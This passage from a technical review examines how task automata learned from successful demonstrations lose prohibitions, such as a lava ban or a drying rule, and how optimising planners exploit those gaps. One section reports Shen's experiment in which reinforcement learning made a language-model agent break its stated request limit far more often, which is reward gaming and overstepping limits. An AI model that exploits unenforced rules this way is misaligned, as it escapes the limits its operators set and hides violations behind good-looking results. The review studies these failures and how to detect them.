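State merging does better when each relevant history is common. In another test, Watanabe and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from a known automaton for the underwater vehicle's mission, which allows the vehicle to visit the shipwreck and the fish in either order. The learner recovered the exact structure, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true values. The less common order, fish first, had a probability of 20%, so about 200 traces would have shown it. The learned automaton's states track which visits the vehicle has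 made, but they do so to represent progress toward the goal. The ban on coral appears only as the absence of any transition labelled coral.

### What a missing transition means

The two-state automaton in the merge-parameter experiment also has no transition labeled lava. The four probabilities out of the initial state add up to 1, which leaves no probability for lava. Whether the automaton forbids lava depends on how its user interprets a missing transition.

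Watanabe and colleagues define the language of a probabilistic automaton as the set of traces with a probability above zero. A missing transition has a probability of zero, so the automaton rejects any trace that contains lava. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' diagrams, a missing arrow instead leaves the state unchanged. Under that convention, the two-state automaton permits lava.

| Behaviour | If a missing transition means rejection | If a missing transition means no change |
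|---|---|---|
| Touching lava, then charging | rejected | accepted |
| Charging while wet | accepted | accepted |

Unconditional and history-dependent prohibitions are lost at different stages. Lava never occurs in a successful trace, so the prefix tree has no lava transition, and merging can't add one because it only rearranges existing transitions. The unconditional prohibition on lava can therefore be lost only when the finished automaton is interpreted. Charging occurs in every successful trace, so the tree has charger transitions, and a merge can attach one to the state in which charging is forbidden. Neither interpretation of the automaton can then restore the history-dependent prohibition.

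Treating missing transitions as rejections prohibits everything new, whether dangerous or not. If the robot moves to a building with benches and an engineer adds "bench" to the alphabet, the automaton will reject every trace in which the robot passes a bench. Treating missing transitions as loops avoids this problem by permitting every event that the demonstrations never included, including dangerous ones. Smoothing, a common technique that gives unseen events a small positive probability, also permits all of these events if the automaton accepts every trace with a probability above zero.

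The loop convention also weakens prohibitions that remain after merging. For example, merging *Dried* with *Start* produces a three-state automaton with no charger transition from *Wet*. Under this convention, a missing transition means no change, so a robot that charges while wet stays in *Wet*. It gets no reward for that charge, but it can still visit a drying tile, charge again and complete the task. The automaton therefore accepts "water, charger, drying, charger", whereas the correct one would have moved permanently to *Reject* after the second event.

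### Learning the smallest language

State merging begins with a strict automaton and makes it more permissive. Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko's *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019) proposes choosing an automaton that permits as little as possible, subject to a limit on its number of states. Because of the limit, only finitely many automata are possible, which is how the approach avoids Gold's negative result. As Roy and colleagues state the problem, the learner receives a set P of successful traces and a size bound n, and must find an automaton A such that

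1. A has at most n states and accepts every trace in P, and
2. no other automaton that meets condition 1 has a language strictly contained in the language of A.

If n states are enough for a stricter automaton, Condition 2 rules out the one-state automaton that accepts everything. The size bound is meant to prevent the opposite extreme, an automaton that accepts only the demonstrations.

Roy and colleagues solve the problem through a series of satisfiability checks. A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

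1. Start with the one-state automaton that accepts everything as the current candidate.
2. Write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some automaton with at most n states accepts all the demonstrations and has a strictly smaller language than the candidate.
3. If the solver finds a solution, build the corresponding automaton, make it the new candidate and return to step 2.
4. If no solution exists, return the current candidate.

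Some variables in the formula describe the new automaton, such as whether event a leads from state p to state q and whether state q is accepting. Others track the old and new automata together as they read the same trace. With these variables, the formula can require the new automaton to reject every trace the old one rejects and at least one trace the old one accepts. If such an accepted trace exists, there is one with at most n² events. The loop must end because each candidate is stricter than the last and there are only finitely many automata with n states.

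Avellaneda and Petrenko's original algorithm instead collects artificial negative examples, traces that show the current candidate isn't minimal. Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on 28 random automata, with 1,000 accepted traces from each. Their method needed about a seventh as many iterations but took about as long. They compared speed, not whether either method recovered the true language.

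Every state must have a transition for every event in this formulation, so the reject state counts towards the limit. The correct grid-world automaton has four states, and a bound of four might therefore seem ideal for the two traces "charger" and "water, drying, charger". But at least three different automata are minimal under that bound. One accepts each of the following:

- "charger" after any number of "water, drying" pairs,
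- "charger" by itself, or "water" followed by any number of drying tiles, including none, and then "charger", and
- any number of water events, then at most one drying tile, then "charger".

Only the automaton with the "water, drying" pairs keeps the drying rule. The other two accept "water, charger". None of the three automata's languages contains another, so all three satisfy the problem statement. The algorithm might first find the automaton that accepts any mixture of water and drying tiles followed by a charger. All three languages are strictly smaller than that one's, so the solver could return any of the three automata next, and the loop would then stop. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that several minimal automata can exist and aim to find just one. Whether the drying rule survives can therefore depend on which solution the solver finds first.

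*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) replaces the comparison of languages with a count of traces. Its criterion selects the automaton that accepts the fewest traces of length at most 2n − 2. Any two automata with at most n states and different languages differ on at least one trace within this length, so an automaton with the lowest count is also minimal in the earlier sense. With n = 4, traces can have up to six events, and the three languages contain three, six and eleven such traces. The criterion therefore selects the automaton with three, which keeps the drying rule.

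It doesn't do so reliably, as the results for other size bounds show. The alphabet is again lava, water, drying and charger.

| States allowed | Traces counted | Lowest count | What the selected automaton accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 2 events | 4 | "charger", alone or after any one other event |
| 3 | up to 4 events | 6 | "charger" or "water", alone or joined in pairs by a drying tile |
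| 4 | up to 6 events | 3 | "charger" after any number of "water, drying" pairs |
| 5 | up to 8 events | 2 | the two demonstrations only |

The selected two-state automaton accepts both "water, charger" and "lava, charger". No two-state automaton can represent both the goal and the ban on lava, because the ban requires a reject state. The one remaining state would have to be both the start state and an accepting state, so the automaton would accept before the robot had done anything.

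With three states, the selected automaton rejects "water, charger" but accepts "water" by itself. It enforces both prohibitions, but the robot can complete its task by stepping in a puddle. Another minimal three-state automaton accepts any mixture of water and drying tiles followed by a charger. It has the right goal and excludes lava, but it permits charging while wet. The first automaton is selected because it accepts only six traces of up to four events, while the second, which is more sensible, accepts 15.

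The size bound therefore needs as much care to set as the merge parameter. To set it correctly, an engineer must know how many states the prohibitions need, which means already knowing something about the prohibitions the learner is supposed to discover. Bordais and Neider address a different problem, the amount of computation the search requires. They prove that deciding whether any automaton within the bound has a count of at most k is NP-complete, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely.

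Even when data are plentiful, an inferred temporal-logic formula can permit traces that the true pattern excludes. Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 traces of ten events from each of 12 common patterns and had two algorithms infer a formula from each set. The patterns included an unconditional prohibition, that an event never occurs, and a history-dependent one, that it never occurs after another event. The better algorithm found a formula at least as strict as the true pattern in five of the 12 cases, and the other did so in three. The experiment capped the size of the formulas, the running time and the length of the traces used to compare candidates, which may partly explain why the remaining formulas were too permissive.

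### When harmless behaviour becomes forbidden

Learners also add rules by mistake. The nine-state automaton from the merge-parameter experiment kept the drying rule, but it also required a robot leaving the carpet to reach a charger in one step, because every demonstration that included the carpet happened to end that way. Watanabe and colleagues note that the behaviour might be intentional, and that more demonstrations would correct the rule if it is not.

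Given the same five demonstrations, the formula learner of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues didn't add this rule, because its language has no "next" operator, which the rule requires. Restricting what a learner can express prevents both false and true prohibitions of a particular form. For example, this learner couldn't express the underwater vehicle's rule about leaving coral within one step, which also uses "next".

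Minimal-language learning can also produce false prohibitions. With five states, the selected automaton accepts only the two demonstrations, so a robot that gets wet and dries off, then does both again, can no longer complete the task. In a test on simulated drone flights, Roy and colleagues inferred formulas under which a drone either glides throughout its flight or never glides, and every change in yaw comes with a change in roll. These formulas may describe the flights accurately, but as task specifications they would forbid a drone from gliding for only part of its flight or turning without banking.

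Raising the merge parameter tends to remove true prohibitions along with false ones. In the demonstrations, no robot charged while wet, and none took a longer walk from the carpet to the charger, so a setting that permits the longer walk may also permit charging while wet.

False prohibitions usually do less harm than missing ones, since a robot that takes an unnecessary detour has broken no rule. But false prohibitions can leave a robot with no acceptable plan. If every charger in a new building is ten tiles from the nearest carpet, a robot that gets wet can never satisfy the nine-state automaton. Its operator will then be tempted to raise the merge parameter until a plan appears, which may remove the drying rule.

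### Unseen events in two other learners

LATMOS, the neural-network task model from Zhan and colleagues, makes up for the lack of failures by generating artificial ones. It takes a successful trace, keeps the events up to some point and replaces the rest with events drawn uniformly at random from the alphabet. It labels the kept events as correct execution and the replacements as failure, and repeats this for every point in the trace.

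In the grid world, suppose the method keeps "water" from the trace "water, drying, charger". The next event is equally likely to be lava, water, drying or charger, and the method labels the resulting sequence a failure in every case. Lava and charger do break a rule after water, but more water is harmless, and drying is what the demonstrator did. Zhan and colleagues assume that most random sequences are incorrect, which they expect to hold for complex observations such as camera images. This assumption is much less plausible with only four possible events.

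Even if the assumption holds, the artificial failures don't reveal which unseen events are forbidden. The procedure creates them from successful demonstrations and random numbers, neither of which contains that information. The network learns from them that departures from the demonstrations are wrong, so any distinction it draws between dangerous and harmless departures must come from their resemblance to the successes.

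Zhan and colleagues tested how LATMOS handles unfamiliar transitions, using 1,000 sequences from each of three automata. They knew the true automata, so they didn't need artificial failures. On test sequences with transitions absent from the training data, the best version of LATMOS classified 86.4% correctly, while ALERGIA scored zero. ALERGIA rejects every trace with an unseen transition, so its score suggests that all of these test sequences should have been accepted. If so, a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The result is evidence that LATMOS can recognise permitted variations, but it gives little indication of whether LATMOS would reject forbidden ones.

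In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, the learner also creates the alphabet. It clusters similar situations from the demonstrations and treats frequently visited clusters as subgoals, such as a red block in its final position. Each subgoal becomes an event. Demonstrators never visit lava, so lava doesn't become an event, and the automaton can't prohibit it even if a missing transition means rejection. The clustering method may also discard rare accidents as noise, so if only a few demonstrations include a slip into water, there may be no event to trigger the drying rule.

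The automaton is stricter about the order of known subgoals. Each state represents the set of subgoals completed so far, and a transition exists only if some demonstration took it. If water and drying tiles both appear often enough to become events, and every wet demonstrator dried off before charging, then the state where only water has been reached has no transition for charging. The automaton therefore enforces the drying rule the first time the robot gets wet.

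That protection can fail if the robot gets wet a second time. The method records each subgoal only once per episode, because a completed step in an assembly task normally stays completed. A robot that gets wet, dries off, gets wet again and then charges therefore produces the sequence "water, drying, charger", which the automaton accepts.

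## How an optimising agent uses the missing prohibition

An automaton that lacks a prohibition does no harm as long as people steer the robot. They follow the rules out of habit or knowledge, the automaton accepts their traces, and nobody learns what else it would accept. The missing prohibition starts to matter when a planner or a reinforcement learner searches for the highest-reward route under the automaton, because the search includes routes that no demonstrator took.

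### Four steps or six

Suppose a strip of lava separates the robot from a charger. The route across the lava takes four steps and the route around it takes six. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and the discount factor is 0.95, so a reward that arrives after n steps is worth 0.95ⁿ.

| Route | Steps | Value if the automaton ignores lava | Value if lava leads to *Reject* |
|---|---|---|---|
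| Across the lava | 4 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Around the lava | 6 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Without the lava rule, the agent crosses the lava because that route is worth 0.08 more, and an optimising agent takes the better route however small the difference. Without a discount, both routes would be worth exactly 1, and the choice would depend on how the planner breaks ties. An engineer who picks a discount factor to make the robot finish sooner therefore also unintentionally makes it cross lava to save two steps.

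A robot trained to imitate the demonstrators would have gone around, as they all did, because it copies what people did in each position and never compares the two routes.

A missing drying rule affects what the agent does after an accident, and it can also lead the agent to get wet deliberately. Suppose the four-step route runs through water instead of lava, and visiting a drying tile adds three steps. Under the correct automaton, the wet route takes seven steps and is worth 0.70, so the agent stays dry and collects 0.74. Without the drying rule, the wet route is worth 0.81, so the agent wades in and charges while wet in every episode. Demonstrators got wet in about three episodes out of 100, when the wind pushed them.

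Subtracting a fixed penalty for touching lava would also change the agent's choice, but only if the penalty exceeds the difference between the two values. A penalty of 0.1 is enough here, but on a map where the way around takes seven steps, the difference is 0.12 and the agent crosses the lava again. The reject state works for a detour of any length because it removes the whole reward.

Even with a reject state, the agent will risk the lava if the chance of slipping in is small enough. If a four-step route beside the lava carries a probability p of slipping in, it is worth 0.81(1 − p), which exceeds the safe route's 0.74 for any p below about 10%. Parac and colleagues assign dead-end traces a reward of −1 instead of 0, which lowers this threshold to about 5% if the slip happens at the second step.

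### When the agent will take the forbidden route

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gives a formal version of the conflict between reward and rules. Let T be the set of trajectories that the environment allows, C the subset that obeys the rules, and V(τ) the task reward for trajectory τ. The two conflict when

max V(τ) over τ in C < max V(τ) over τ in T but not in C.

Shen also requires C to contain a trajectory that completes the task, so that the agent has an honest alternative. For a task automaton, V is the discounted reward for acceptance, and the inequality splits into three conditions.

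1. The forbidden route is cheaper than every permitted one under the learned reward.
2. The robot can physically take the forbidden route, and its planner can find it.
3. The forbidden event does not stop the automaton from accepting. Either the labelling function has no symbol for it, or the automaton reads the symbol and carries on.

Treating missing transitions as rejections means the third condition no longer holds for lava. It still holds for an unlabelled hazard, such as a wet floor that no sensor reports, and for charging while wet after a bad merge.

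Shen tested these conditions on a language model with about four billion parameters. In one task, the model completed computing jobs partly by sending requests to an external service. Its instructions limited the number of requests, but the software did not enforce the limit, and extra requests produced more finished work. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the amount of work raised the share of attempts that broke a rule from 27.1% to 75.0%. It also raised verified work from 0.675 to 0.908, on a scale where 1 is the full amount. A model trained with the same reward, but with 1 subtracted for any violation, broke a rule in 8.3% of attempts.

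The comparison between the two trained models is good evidence that omitting the rule from the reward caused the increase. The agents were language models rather than planners with automata, and their instructions stated the rule, an advantage that a robot with a learned automaton lacks. Simulated robots behave similarly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with hazards, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved high returns while violating the safety limits.

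### What brings the gap into the open

A gap can stay hidden during training because one of the conditions happens not to be met. Suppose the lava lies in a far corner, away from every charger. No short route crosses it, so an agent with the defective automaton still avoids it. If someone moves a charger to the far side of the lava, the same agent crosses the lava on the next run, although neither the automaton nor the planner has changed. Inverse reward design, a method that treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, addresses this kind of failure.

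The layout of the old map may even have made the rule impossible to break. Parac and colleagues describe a version of their coffee-delivery task in which the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. A learner that looks for the smallest reward machine would leave coffee out, because every trace that reaches the office already includes it. The resulting machine fits all the observed traces, but in a building with a second door the agent would arrive at the office without coffee. Similarly, if the only path from the water to the charger runs over a drying tile, every wet robot dries off before charging, whether or not the automaton requires it. An engineer watching the robot on that map would conclude that the automaton included the rule.

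A more capable robot can have the same effect as a new map. Suppose a ledge on the lava route slows the original robot, so that crossing takes eight steps. The crossing is then worth 0.66, and the robot goes around even without a lava rule. A new robot that climbs the ledge easily enough to cross in four steps will go through the lava.

The planner can also improve. It may never consider the lava if it searches only near the demonstrated routes, but it will find it once it searches the whole map. Shen's experiments show that more optimisation can increase violations even when the reward stays the same. In one training run, a quarter of the tasks offered a profitable violation. At an early stage, the agent committed such violations in 18.8% of test attempts on the computing task. After 128 training updates, it did so in 97.9%.

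The planner's freedom to choose any behaviour the automaton permits is the main reason for learning an automaton, but it also exposes missing prohibitions. Watanabe and colleagues trained an automaton on an underwater mission in which the vehicle usually visited the shipwreck before the fish. When they moved the fish onto the route to the wreck, the planner visited the fish first. This was correct, since the task allows either order, and a policy tied to the original map might have failed. But the planner departs from the demonstrators' habits whenever the automaton permits it, and it cannot distinguish a habit from a rule that the automaton failed to record.

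Held-out successful demonstrations can't reveal the gap, because the defective automaton accepts them all. Scoring the agent's runs with the learned automaton doesn't reveal it either. The route across the lava counts as a success and takes a third less time, so the results look like an improvement. Shen similarly argues that an evaluation of a language-model agent can confirm that the work is good without checking whether the agent was authorised to do it that way. To find the gap, engineers have to run the planner on maps where the agent could do better by breaking a rule, and someone who knows the rules has to inspect the routes.

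Data from the deployed agent may not correct the automaton. Parac and colleagues warn that traces collected by an agent exploiting its current reward machine concentrate on near-optimal paths and can lack dead ends. Their learner at least receives a reliable signal when an episode ends in failure. If nobody reports that the robot touched lava, a team that adds accepted runs to its dataset will label lava crossings as successful demonstrations.

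### No direct test with a learned automaton

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which an agent trained on a learned task automaton or reward machine broke a rule that the learner had missed. For automata, the argument therefore relies on calculations like the ones above and on experiments with other kinds of learned model.

Watanabe and colleagues produced the two-state automaton that requires only a charger, and they built a planner, but they report no plan made with that automaton. For the charging task, they planned only with automata from learners that had been given the safety rule in advance. They used one of these to plan on new maps and for a robot that could move only diagonally, and every plan obeyed the rules. In another test, the robot stood in for a car that had to avoid a pedestrian. It could take a detour through water as long as it dried off on the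 carpet before charging. If the automaton had lacked the drying rule, stopping at the carpet would have added time and served no purpose.

Besides minimising the robot's costs, the planner favours traces with a high probability under the automaton, on the assumption that demonstrators show preferred behaviour more often. This pulls the plan back towards what people did, which might help to make up for the missing prohibition. The two-state automaton gives a plain tile a probability of 0.57, water 0.17 and a charger 0.12. The preference for probable traces therefore penalises a step onto water more than one onto a plain tile, but less than one onto a charger.

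A planner that maximises only the probability of the whole trace will sometimes choose a route through water. A six-step dry route with five plain tiles and a charger has probability 0.57⁵ × 0.12 = 0.0072. A four-step route with one water tile has probability 0.57² × 0.17 × 0.12 = 0.0066, so the planner chooses the dry route. If the water saved three steps instead of two, the dry route's probability would fall to 0.0041 and the planner would choose the water. Once the robot is wet, the planner sends it straight to the charger, because each extra step on a detour to the carpet would lower the probability. Favouring familiar behaviour therefore discourages routes through water, but it cannot restore the drying rule. The planner would never cross lava, which has a probability of zero in this automaton.

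### Planning with flawed maps of unsafe space

The closest measurements are for learned maps of unsafe space, not automata. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulated a robot moving through four mazes, each with a forbidden region the learner had to infer. They turned each learned map into a grid, computed the shortest path through the cells marked safe, and had a simple controller follow it from 20 starting points. The reward at each step was minus the distance to the goal, with a small deduction for effort, so returns are negative and values closer to zero are better.

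Two of the maps came from existing methods used as baselines. ICSDICE learns constraints from expert behaviour and a second dataset that may contain violations. SMODICE is an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to produce a map. The table compares them with a planner given the true forbidden region. Each cell gives the return, then the share of time steps spent inside that region.

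| Maze | True map | ICSDICE map | SMODICE map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2, 1.8% | −45.8, 17.4% | −47.1, 17.5% |
| Wide | −70.2, 3.2% | −63.4, 20.0% | −58.2, 22.6% |
| Disk | −48.5, 0% | −47.1, 14.0% | −46.4, 18.1% |
| Zigzag | −68.3, 6.0% | −56.4, 20.9% | −45.6, 23.0% |

In all four mazes, both planners with flawed maps earned more reward than the planner with the true map, even though they reached the goal slightly less often. They spent between 14% and 23% of their time in forbidden space. Some of the violations come from the controller, which cuts across corners even when the plan is correct. This explains why the planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its time in forbidden space, but not most of the violations by the planners with flawed maps.

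Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses higher-return variations on the expert's behaviour to infer what is forbidden, produced more accurate maps. On average, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions (their shared area divided by their combined area) was 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE. Violations fell to between 4% and 9%, and returns fell to just above those of the planner with the true map. In three of the mazes, the four planners rank in the same order by return as by violations. In the Obstacle maze, the two rankings differ only in the order of the two baselines, which are nearly tied on both measures.

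A planner goes around safe cells that its map wrongly marks as forbidden, but it uses forbidden cells wrongly marked as safe whenever they shorten the path. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a related risk for learners that score how safe each action is. When the score is close to 0.5, meaning the learner is unsure, a high reward can make a trajectory look promising and lead the agent into unsafe behaviour.

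The mazes also test the claim that an imitator would have gone around. Zhang and colleagues included IQ-Learn, which copies the expert's behaviour without making a map. In every maze, it spent less time in forbidden space (0.1% to 12.4%) than either baseline planner. Imitation removed the incentive to take forbidden shortcuts, but the robot could still wander into forbidden space by mistake. It also reached the goal from only five to 14 of the 20 starting points, and its returns were the lowest of all.

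These results support the general mechanism, but they are limited evidence about task automata. The forbidden regions depend only on position, like the lava rule, so the mazes do not test anything like the drying rule. The baseline learners also had data beyond successful demonstrations.

### Earning more than the expert

If the demonstrators did as well as the rules allow, an agent can get a higher return than they did only by breaking a rule. Checking for returns above the demonstrators' is therefore a natural way to detect violations, and it would have flagged both baselines in every maze.

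The alarm gives little indication of how serious the problem is. In the Disk maze, the baseline planners earned only 3% to 4% more than the planner with the true map, yet they spent 14% and 18% of their time in violation. An engineer who ignored differences under 5% as noise would have missed both planners' violations. With an undiscounted reward of 1 for acceptance, the alarm could never go off, because the route across the lava and the route around it earn the same. It would be better to monitor the number of steps. On a new map, nobody has demonstrated the task, so there is no return to compare the agent's with.

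An agent can also break rules without earning more. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot earned its reward mainly by moving forward, while a hidden rule limited how fast its joints could turn. With the ICSDICE constraint, the robot broke the rule in 82 of 1,000 steps on average and earned 2,265, compared with 15 steps and 2,449 with the constraint from Zhang and colleagues' own method. Treating the higher return as a sign of rule-breaking would have pointed to the robot that broke the rule less often.

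False alarms arise when the expert could have done better without breaking the rules. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people who control a robot arm with a joystick that moves only some of its axes at a time. The joystick makes their demonstrations slow and jerky, although smooth movement is allowed. A robot trained to copy such demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object and place it. A robot trained with Li and colleagues' method, which lets it look for faster ways to reach the same goal, took 12 seconds. At a discount of 0.95 per second, the faster robot's reward is about 90 times as large, and nothing in the paper suggests that it broke a rule.

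Li and colleagues got this speed by removing a source of caution. Earlier similar methods gave a low value to any state the demonstrators had not visited, which discouraged the robot from exploring shortcuts. Their method instead finds stretches of the robot's own path that begin and end in familiar states, and gives the states in between intermediate values, as steps towards the goal. This makes sense if the demonstrators avoided those states because of the joystick, but the demonstrations don't show whether people were unable to take a shortcut or chose not to. If a robot in the grid world crossed lava between two familiar tiles, the method would give the lava tiles intermediate values too.

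## Adding examples of forbidden behaviour

A single labelled violation can preserve the drying rule. In the earlier example, a state-merging learner with the successes "charger" and "water, drying, charger" could merge *Wet* with *Start*, which made charging while wet acceptable. If an engineer adds the trace "water, charger" and labels it as rejected, the charger event in the learner's tree leads from *Start* to an accepting state and from *Wet* to a rejecting one. Merging *Start* and *Wet* would then make the same event lead from one state to both acceptance and rejection. A deterministic automaton can't do that, so the learner keeps the two states separate and preserves the rule.

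The standard algorithm of this kind is RPNI, which José Oncina and Pedro García proposed in 1992. According to *Learning Several Languages from Labeled Strings* (2018), RPNI merges two states only if the resulting automaton still accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one. Because RPNI ignores how often each example occurs, one negative example of the violation is enough to keep *Wet* and *Start* apart, whereas ALERGIA needed three slips in 100 demonstrations. For the same reason, a single wrong label can block a good merge.

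### What one label leaves open

With only this negative example, RPNI learns the drying rule but not the goal. It first tries merging *Charged-1* with *Start*, and no negative example rules that out. It ends with a two-state automaton whose initial state is accepting, so a robot that never moves counts as having completed the task.

Unfinished traces solve this problem. If the episode ends when the robot first charges, every shorter beginning of a successful trace is incomplete, so the learner can label it as rejected without asking anyone. The two demonstrations supply the empty trace, "water", and "water, drying" as rejected examples. With these, RPNI returns the three-state automaton that accepts "charger" after any number of "water, drying" pairs.

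None of these examples contains lava, so whether the automaton forbids it still depends on how its user interprets a missing transition. If every state must have a transition for every event, lava can lead from each of the three states to any of the three. That gives 27 automata that have no reject state, differ only in their treatment of lava, and fit the data equally well.

Three more negative examples force the learner to add a new state. Rejecting "lava" rules out a lava transition from *Start* to *Charged*, rejecting "lava, charger" rules out one back to *Start*, and rejecting "lava, drying, charger" rules out one to *Wet*. These examples cover only a robot that is dry when it touches lava, so the lava transition out of *Wet* needs its own examples.

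Labelling "water, charger" as forbidden doesn't rule out longer wet routes. An automaton could reject that trace and still accept "water, drying, water, charger", in which the robot dries off once, gets wet again and charges while still wet. RPNI happens to reject the longer trace here because it merges *Dried* with *Start*, but the examples would also fit an automaton in which water has no effect after the first visit to a drying tile.

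### Which negatives a learner needs

Oncina and García proved that every DFA has a characteristic sample, a finite set of labelled traces from which RPNI is certain to recover it. Further correctly labelled traces do no harm. The size of the sample grows only polynomially with the number of states. It has to meet two conditions:

1. For every transition that can lead to acceptance, the sample contains a successful trace that uses it.
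2. For every pair of states the learner might wrongly merge, the sample contains a continuation that succeeds from one state and fails from the other.

For the grid world, with missing transitions treated as rejections, eleven traces are enough.

| Label | Traces |
|---|---|
| Accepted | "charger"; "drying, charger"; "water, drying, charger"; "water, water, drying, charger" |
| Rejected as unfinished | the empty trace; "water"; "drying"; "water, drying"; "water, water" |
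| Rejected as forbidden | "water, charger"; "water, water, charger" |

The five unfinished traces come with the successes, so somebody has to supply only two violations. The second violation stops the learner from treating another step in the water as equivalent to drying off. The successes may be harder to get, because demonstrators have no reason to make the detour in "drying, charger".

Engineers can't check whether a collection contains a characteristic sample, because the definition of such a sample depends on the automaton to be learned. They can, however, favour near misses, which are failures that differ from a success by one added or removed event. "Water, charger" is "water, drying, charger" without the drying tile, so the omission must explain the failure. "Water, lava, charger" breaks both rules, so a learned automaton can reject it because of the lava and still permit wet charging,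 or reject it because of the wet charging and still permit lava.

Random failures are often ambiguous in this way. Of the 40 possible traces with at most three events before the first charger, 32 are forbidden. Fourteen of these break only the lava rule, seven break only the drying rule, and 11 break both. The problem is worse with longer traces. If ten random events drawn from lava, water and drying precede the charger, fewer than one trace in 100 breaks only the drying rule, because nearly all contain lava. An engineer would need about 344 random traces of this length for a 95% chance of finding one that breaks only the drying rule.

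Even with good examples, finding the smallest automaton that fits them is NP-hard, as Gold proved in 1978. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, cite Pitt and Warmuth's stronger result that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest. RPNI runs in polynomial time, so its result is not always minimal, as *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) points out.

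Small tasks are manageable in practice. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) uses a satisfiability solver to find several small automata whose intersection is the task. With four symbols and two automata, the method handled up to 190 labelled examples within a ten-minute limit. On the grid world, another algorithm conjectured fewer than 60 examples from two demonstrations, and the method recovered the task exactly from those examples.

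### Recorded and simulated failures

A team that has kept recordings of failures can use them without collecting new data, but sensor errors can corrupt them. Parac and colleagues learn reward machines from noisy traces by sampling several possible event sequences from each recording and giving more weight to those that appear more often. Suppose a robot charges while wet, the episode counts as a failure, and the water detector gives a 90% probability that the robot was in water. About 90 of 100 samples will contain "water, charger" and ten will contain only "charger", which wrongly labels an ordinary success as a failure. Because those ten have little weight, the learner can disregard them. The method also discards examples whose weight falls below a threshold, which saves computation but could remove a rare violation that the sensors barely detected.

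An agent can fail in a simulator without damaging anything. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) learns automata that control an agent in the video game Minecraft. The agent carries out the current automaton's plan, and if the run reaches an accepting state without the intended result, its trace becomes a negative example. To test this, the researchers introduced errors into correct automata for collecting 16 materials. Simulated runs exposed the errors 93.6% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore, which is rare in the game.

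These runs test whether the agent achieved the goal of obtaining the material. A simulated robot that charges while wet also reaches the charger, so the run will count as a success unless somebody who already knows the rule has programmed the damage into the simulation. Chen and colleagues relied on a person for the prohibitions in their experiments.

### Asking whether a trace is allowed

Zhan and colleagues gave the danger of demonstrating failures as a reason for learning from successes alone. Labelling traces avoids this danger, because a trace is only a list of events and a person can label it without anyone carrying it out. For example, a robot's owner can reject the trace "water, charger" without the robot having to charge while wet.

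Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton through two kinds of query, which *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) defines. In a membership query, the learner asks a teacher whether a given trace belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a trace on which the automaton is wrong.

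In the grid world, L* first makes membership queries for the empty trace, each single event, and "charger" followed by each event. The answer is yes only for "charger" alone. The first automaton therefore loops on lava, water and drying and accepts at the charger, so it encodes the goal but neither prohibition. These queries have not exposed the missing prohibitions, so the equivalence query must do so.

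If the teacher returns "water, charger", L* adds that trace and its prefixes to its table and queries continuations of each. It then queries "lava, charger" and "lava, drying, charger" without being given either trace, and ends with the correct four-state automaton. This takes 43 membership queries in total. A program can automatically answer no to the 24 in which the trace continues after a charge, which leaves 19 for a person.

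If the teacher returns "lava, charger" instead, the next automaton treats water as unrecoverable, like lava, because L* has not yet queried whether a wet robot can recover. The successful demonstration "water, drying, charger" is then the counterexample that corrects it.

*CEDAR* also needed little human input. The system learned to sleep at night from eight human counterexamples, to mine only at night from five, and to stay in one type of forest from four. In five trials of the sleeping rule, the agent found a diamond and obeyed the rule every time. Two agents that write their own programs never did both in the same trial, even with a built-in reminder to sleep. Five trials are few, however. All the counterexamples also came from one of the researchers, who knew what each rule meant, and a wrong counterexample would have taught the system the wrong rule.

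Equivalence queries are the difficult part for a person, who has to inspect a whole automaton and notice what is missing. L*LM, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, avoids them and puts the membership queries to a language model. In the better of its two versions, the learner finds two of the smallest automata that fit the labels so far, picks a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and queries the language model about it. If one candidate has the drying rule and the other lacks it, "water, charger" is such a trace. The learner thus finds the near miss itself, provided that an automaton containing the rule is among its candidates.

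They tested this on the grid world with two demonstrations and the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. In each round, the learner could ask the model between zero and 32 questions and also conjectured labels from the demonstrations. They scored each automaton by the number of bits needed to describe it together with the demonstrations. Without questions, the learner never matched the correct automaton's score within the allotted rounds. With more questions, its scores tended to improve, and many runs recovered the correct automaton exactly.

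Even with all three rules in the prompt, the learner needed five to 15 rounds. The printed record of one session suggests why the model's answers were not enough. For "charger, water", the model noted that the trace contained a charger and answered yes without checking the other rules. The answer was correct, but the same reasoning would also lead it to accept "water, charger". Removing the drying rule from the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly for the version that uses distinguishing questions, because labels conjectured from the demonstrations made up for the missing rule.

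Letting the model answer "unsure" also improved the results. The distinguishing version ignores these answers and moves to another query. L* cannot do this, so its version treats "unsure" as "no", which can prohibit behaviour only because the model was unsure about it.

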